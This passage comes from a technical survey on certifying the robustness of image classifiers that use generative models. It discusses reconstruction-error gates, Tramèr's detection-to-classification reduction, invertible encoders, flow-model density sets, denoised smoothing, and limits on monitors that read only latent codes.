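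An autoencoder gate is easier to analyse because it produces only one reconstruction per input. The verifier still has to prove that the error is large, since, as Bouman and Heskes found, an autoencoder can reconstruct inputs far outside its training data. Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, obtain such a proof by changing the autoencoder's design. Their encoder describes an input by how well it fits a set of learned intervals, one for each feature in each unit. For any input that lies far enough outside the intervals in every feature they restrict, the encoder produces almost the same "empty" code. The reconstruction is then close to one fixed point, so the error is at least the distance from the input to that point, minus a small allowance.

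The bound requires a decoder with a known limit on how fast its output can change, but the main accuracy results use a different decoder. The bound also doesn't cover the more common type of anomaly, in which only a few features are unusual. The system works on tables of numbers and has no classifier, but it shows that a suitable design can make it possible to prove that the reconstruction error will be large.

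### Is rejecting easier than classifying?

Tramèr proved a limit on how much easier it is to flag an attacked image than to label it correctly. One can turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at ε/2.

Take a system that satisfies the stricter property around x with a budget of 8/255, and suppose an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to get x′. The new classifier works as follows:

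1. Run the original system on x′. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within 4/255 of x′ that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.

The search in step 2 always has an accepted input to find, because x itself is accepted and is within 4/255 of x′. Any accepted input it finds is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of x, so its label must be y.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips cannot turn 000 into 111. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what it received.

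Step 2 may be impractically slow. The accepted inputs could occupy a tiny part of the ball, and no known method is sure to find one of them quickly for a deep network. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, and its failures appear on new images. It is therefore doubtful, though possible, that extra computation alone would produce a much more robust classifier.

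The reduction gives a quick check on claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published defences and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's reported results on CIFAR-10 implied 75% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 2.9. By the reduction, this would give a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of up to 1.45, when the best existing classifier had 30%. Another detector was reported to be robust on MNIST to changes of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of these defences had been tested only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of them.

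The same check applies to a reconstruction-error gate. A designer who reports 90% robustness at 8/255 after adding a gate to an ordinary classifier is also claiming a way to build a classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255. In 2021, the best known robustness at that distance was about 79% for classifiers trained without extra data.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a system can reject every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2, which makes the system robust at ε. Clean accuracy may fall, because the system also rejects genuine images near a boundary.

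So rejection can still double the budget at the same accuracy, and the certified results come close to this. Tramèr compared a classifier certified on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 with Sheikholeslami and colleagues' system, which he credits with 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the second system's figures may include rejected clean images. The reduction is also less informative about certified systems, because extra computation clearly can help with proofs, and a verifier with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier.

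The reduction also does not apply to every kind of attack, because its proof uses the triangle inequality, which fails for some measures of an attack's size, such as the area of a sticker an attacker places on an object. The reduction covers only altered versions of genuine images, so it does not limit how well a gate can reject foreign ones.

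## Methods that do without a reconstruction-error gate

A designer needs a gate because real inputs almost never lie exactly in the generator's range. Other methods close this gap or prove guarantees that hold despite it. They differ in what they prove and in the conditions under which the proof applies to a real input.

| Method | What the proof covers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible encoding head | f's label for every image whose code lies in Z | Images of the intended kind have codes in Z |
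| Flow model | f's label on a set of images with high density under the model | Foreign images have low density |
| Nearest class by distance | The label is constant within half the gap between two distances | The exact smallest distance for every class |
| Denoised smoothing | A majority label is constant within a radius of the input | Random samples, but no property of the generator |
| Encoder with a limited slope | The label is constant within a radius of the input | A proved limit on how fast the code changes |
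| Monitor that reads only the code | True safety stays above a floor | A limit on how much safety varies between states with the same code |

### Invertible encoding heads

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, raise three objections to verifying a classifier through a separate encoder and decoder, as GenProve does. First, the encoder may map an image with the intended change outside the certified set of codes, or map an unrelated image into it. Second, the verifier checks the decoder's reconstructions, so if the decoder never draws eyeglasses, the verifier may certify that eyeglasses don't affect the classifier even though no image it checked had any. Third, verifying through a large decoder takes a lot of computation. Their own design solves the last two problems but not the first.

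They split the classifier into early layers A, which turn the image into a list of features, and late layers B, which turn the features into a label, so that f(x) = B(A(x)). They then train an invertible network E that turns the features into a code of the same length. The verifier proves

for all z in Z, B(E⁻¹(z)) = y

The decoder helps train E and draw counterexamples, but the proof does not use it. If a real image x has a code E(A(x)) in Z, then E⁻¹ maps that code back to exactly the features A(x), so f(x) = y. This result applies to the original image and needs no reconstruction or margin.

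In one test, the verifier had to prove that a gender classifier with about 6,000 ReLUs gives the same answer along the line between the codes of a face and its mirror image. Using the older approach with two fairly small decoders, it proved 61 and 64 of 100 cases, taking about 7 and 22 seconds per case. With the largest decoder, it proved none. With the invertible head, it proved between 88 and 99 cases, taking at most 2.7 seconds per case. It also proved 92 to 96 of 100 cases on three datasets when the head was used with ResNet18, a much deeper classifier.

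Part of this gain comes from analysing less of the network. In the fastest version, the verifier handled a single layer of 64 activations. The proof doesn't cover the early layers, which may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features, so an attacker might still move an image's code from one certified set to another. The proof also remains valid if A gives a 4 and a 9 the same features, even though both then get the same label.

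The certified sets are also small. The line between two photographs' codes includes those two codes, but a new photograph's code will almost never lie on it. A box of codes could cover new photographs, but the largest box Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify extended only 0.01 either way in each coordinate, and verification succeeded for fewer than 10% of the images they tried. If codes followed a standard normal distribution in each of 32 coordinates, even a box of this size at the centre would contain about one code in 10⁶⁷.

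A failed proof isn't conclusive either, because the decoder doesn't exactly invert the encoder. On faces, only 34% of the counterexamples decoded to a picture on which f also failed. For each of the others, a short search starting from the counterexample found a genuine failure nearby.

### Flow models and high-density sets

A flow model is a generator F that can run backwards. Its code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and every image x has exactly one code, F⁻¹(x), from which F reproduces it perfectly. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for a digit, a letter or pure static, so the gate would accept them all.

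*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) uses density instead of reconstruction error. Density measures how much probability the model places around an image. *VeriFlow* builds F from steps that are easy to undo. A typical step splits its input into two halves, a and b, and replaces b with b + m(a), where m is a ReLU network. Since a doesn't change, subtracting m(a) restores b.

The high-density set for a probability q contains the images whose density is above some cut-off, with the cut-off chosen so that a share q of the model's own images fall in the set. In most flow models this set has a complicated shape, because F stretches some regions more than others and lowers the density there. VeriFlow's steps stretch volume by the same factor everywhere, so the images with the highest density come from the codes with the highest density. The codes follow a distribution whose density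 falls as the L1 norm rises. The high-density set therefore consists of the images F(z) for all codes with

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| ≤ r

where r is the value that the sum stays below for a share q of random codes. This region has flat sides, so a verifier can describe it exactly.

Once a verifier has proved that f returns y on the whole set, the system can check an input x by computing F⁻¹(x) and summing the absolute values of its entries. If the sum is at most r, x is in the set, so f(x) = y even if an attacker made x. The check requires no search and no threshold on distance.

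However, the set may not match the real data. For models of single MNIST digits, Abu Zaid and colleagues first compared the norms of real images' codes with the norms the model assumes. For zeros, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0375, which could easily be due to chance. If the mismatch is moderate, a designer can adjust r until the set contains the desired share of held-out images, much like calibrating τ.

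They then tested whether the codes spread evenly in all directions, as the model also assumes, and found that they don't. Only about half of the coordinates passed a test of whether positive and negative values were equally common, and the codes completely failed a second test of their directions. The codes' norms are correct but their directions are wrong, which suggests that parts of the set contain no real digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that their sets cover the real data well but probably also include images that don't belong to it.

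Adjusting r doesn't solve this, because r depends only on the norm. A letter would pass the check if its code had a small norm, even if the code pointed in a direction that no zero's code does. The proof that f returns "0" for the letter would still be correct, but the label would be wrong.

Verification is also at an early stage. The code has 784 numbers, so the verifier loses the main benefit of a short code. In the published experiment, the tool behaved erratically when it combined several networks, so Abu Zaid and colleagues used a small box containing less than 1% of the high-density set. For a two-layer classifier, they proved in 3.7 seconds that changing any image from this box by up to 0.001 leaves its label the same. Proving this for about 160 to 170 individual images takes the same amount of time.

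### Choosing the class with the nearest generated image

A system can also classify x directly by its distance from the generated images of each class, as Analysis by Synthesis does for digits. Let d₁ be the exact distance from x to the nearest image of the closest class, and d₂ the distance for the second-closest class. Since a change of size ε alters each distance by at most ε, the label stays the same as long as

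ε < (d₂ − d₁) / 2

No larger radius holds in general, because if x lies on the straight line between its nearest 4 and its nearest 9, moving it by this radius towards the more distant one makes the two equally close.

Gradient search may overstate both distances in this formula. Overstating d₁ only makes the radius smaller, but overstating d₂ could make it too large. Gradient search is therefore enough for d₁, but d₂ needs a lower bound, which means proving that no code of any other class gives an image closer than that bound.

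Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, give an example of searches that miss closer images. They used one generator G(z, c) that takes the class c as an extra input. For each of ten classes, they ran 200 search steps from each of ten starts and chose the class with the lowest value of

‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β log P(z)

The second term penalises unusual codes, and β sets its weight. Accuracy on clean MNIST digits rose with more starts or steps, as it had for Defense-GAN, so the shorter searches must have missed better codes.

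The penalty raised clean accuracy on MNIST from 86.7% to 97.5%. The half-gap formula still holds, because for any fixed code the penalty doesn't depend on x, so the lowest value for each class still changes by at most ε. Alirezaei and Tasdizen describe the method as robust "by construction" but don't derive a certificate. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the method's accuracy was 85.8% on MNIST and 36.9% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 92.0% and 71.7% for adversarial training.

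The radius also depends on the norm. Analysis by Synthesis kept 80% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 1.5, but only 8% when attackers could change every pixel by up to 0.3.

A nearest-class rule also needs a way to handle static, since even static has a nearest class. Schott and colleagues add a small constant to every class's score before turning the scores into probabilities, which works like a soft gate. When x is far from every class, the constant outweighs the scores and all ten probabilities approach 10%.

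These results may be hard to repeat on more complex images. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) warns that success on MNIST often doesn't carry over to other datasets. It cites a team that struggled to train an accurate model of this kind on CIFAR-10 and tested on a two-class version of the dataset instead.

### Denoised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs a classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one and a clear majority cannot disappear. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority label stays the same for every L2 change smaller than

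R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common label, p_B is the probability of the second most common, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem holds for any function from images to labels, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier together, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) restates. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser.

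Because of this generality, a bad generator can't make the certificate false, though it can shrink the certified radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier gives the right label to 90% of the denoised copies and one wrong label to the other 10%. The radius is then 0.64. If a worse denoiser changes the split to 70% and 30%, the radius falls to 0.26, and at 50% each it is zero.

Denoised smoothing also centres its certificate on the input it receives. If an altered image x′ has a certified radius larger than the attacker's budget ε, the original x lies within that radius and gets the same label. Unlike the local acceptance test for reconstructions, denoised smoothing doesn't need to assume that x has a good reconstruction.

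The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each method labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the L2 budget.

| L2 budget | Custom denoiser (2020) | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 14.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | not reported | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | not reported | 23.4% | 13.1% |

A large radius requires a lot of noise, which can lead the diffusion model to add details that weren't in the original image. Carlini and colleagues think this explains the weak results at large radii, since the added details can belong to another class. They got better results by removing all the noise in one step than by using the usual series of small steps. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the series adds fresh noise at each step.

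DiffPure also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, and better attacks removed most of its reported accuracy. A smoothed classifier's certified predictions hold against any attack within the radius, apart from a small chance that the random samples were misleading. But the certified radii are small. An attacker who may change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can make an L2 change of up to 1.74, and Carlini and colleagues certified only 35.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.0. Latent-space certificates are useful for visible changes such as a turn of the head, which are far outside such a radius.

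Certification is also slow, because it needs thousands of noisy copies. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method takes about 26 minutes per ImageNet image. It also reports that DensePure, another diffusion-based method, took 36 minutes and reached a higher certified accuracy of 67.0% at a budget of 1.0.

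### Carrying a radius from codes to images

A proof about codes can also give a radius around a real image if the encoder E has a known limit L on how fast the code changes:

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

If a classifier that reads the code provably keeps its label within distance r of E(x), it keeps its label for every change to the image smaller than r/L. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, use this rule with an encoder whose layers never increase distances, so L = 1. They get r from randomised smoothing on the codes. Their formal theorem instead adds the noise to the image, a case this argument doesn't cover. They tested the method on coloured digits, with the link between colour and label reversed after training. At a radius of 0.25, they certified 53.2% of the test images, compared with at most 10.5% for earlier methods.

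The rule could also protect a system in which f takes the reconstruction G(E(x)) as input. If E(x) is more than L·ε inside the certified set Z, no permitted change can move the code out of Z, and the output stays y. The attacker can't push the system to a different certified label, as they might if it used a search. But the guarantee doesn't cover codes in the outer part of Z. With L = 1, ε = 1.5 and codes between −3 and 3 in each coordinate, only codes between −1.5 and 1.5 qualify. Under a standard bell curve, that is about 75% of two-number codes but only 6% of 20-number codes.

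The limit L must be proved too. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use a large pretrained encoder and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class's codes, which gives a simple formula for r. They report certified accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5. However, they estimate L near each image with CLEVER, a statistical method. If the estimate is too low, the stated radius is too large, so the reported accuracy is not strictly proven.

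### Monitors that see only the latent code

A simpler monitor could read only the code, not the original input. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) proved that such a monitor sometimes cannot work, however well it is designed. They studied control problems in which an encoder compresses the state of a physical system and can give different states the same code.

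In their example, the state has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The system is safe as long as

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂

is not negative, where ℓ is a positive constant. The first number stays at 0, while the second grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly 0. If x₂ starts at 0, h stays at 1 forever. If x₂ starts slightly above 0, h eventually falls below any limit. The code is 0 throughout both runs and the controller takes the same actions, so any monitor that reads only codes and actions gives the same output for both. A model that predicts the next code is also exactly right in both runs, so checking its predictions doesn't help.

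The proof needs three conditions: the hidden number grows by itself, it never affects the code, and safety falls without limit as the number grows. If the loss of safety levels off instead, a designer can subtract the largest possible loss and still get a certificate.

For such milder cases, Mootz and colleagues prove a lower bound on true safety. The designer defines a safety score on the codes, which must not exceed the true safety of one chosen reference state for each code. The controller must also limit how fast the score can fall. True safety then never drops below

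−(model-error margin + fibre defect)

The model-error margin grows with the largest error in predicting how the code moves. The fibre defect is the largest amount by which a reachable state can be less safe than the reference state with the same code. In one example, the score is 0.5 and the hidden number can reduce safety by 0.4, so the guaranteed safety is 0.1. To guarantee that the system stays safe, the designer has to keep the score high enough to cover both the model-error margin and the fibre defect.

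They also trained encoders for a cart that balances a pole on a short track. Half had the extra training goal of keeping the cart's position recoverable from the code. The error in predicting the code didn't distinguish these encoders from the others, but the estimated fibre defect did, with a median of 0.032 for encoders with the extra goal and 0.803 for the rest. The bound left a usable safe region for 29 of 30 encoders with the extra goal, but for none of the 29 others that kept the cart on the track. These are estimates from samples, so they don't certify any of the encoders.

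The impossibility result doesn't apply directly to a reconstruction-error gate, because the gate also compares the reconstruction with the original input. Suppose an encoder maps two images of a street, identical except for a pedestrian in one, to the same code. Both images then have the same reconstruction but different reconstruction errors, so a gate could in principle reject one and accept the other. In practice, leaving the pedestrian out of the reconstruction may not add enough error to push the total above τ.

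The result matters more for the parts of the system that use only the code. A check that z* lies in Z and a classifier that takes the reconstruction as input each give the same answer for both streets. The reconstruction error also can't reflect anything the camera doesn't record, such as worn brakes.
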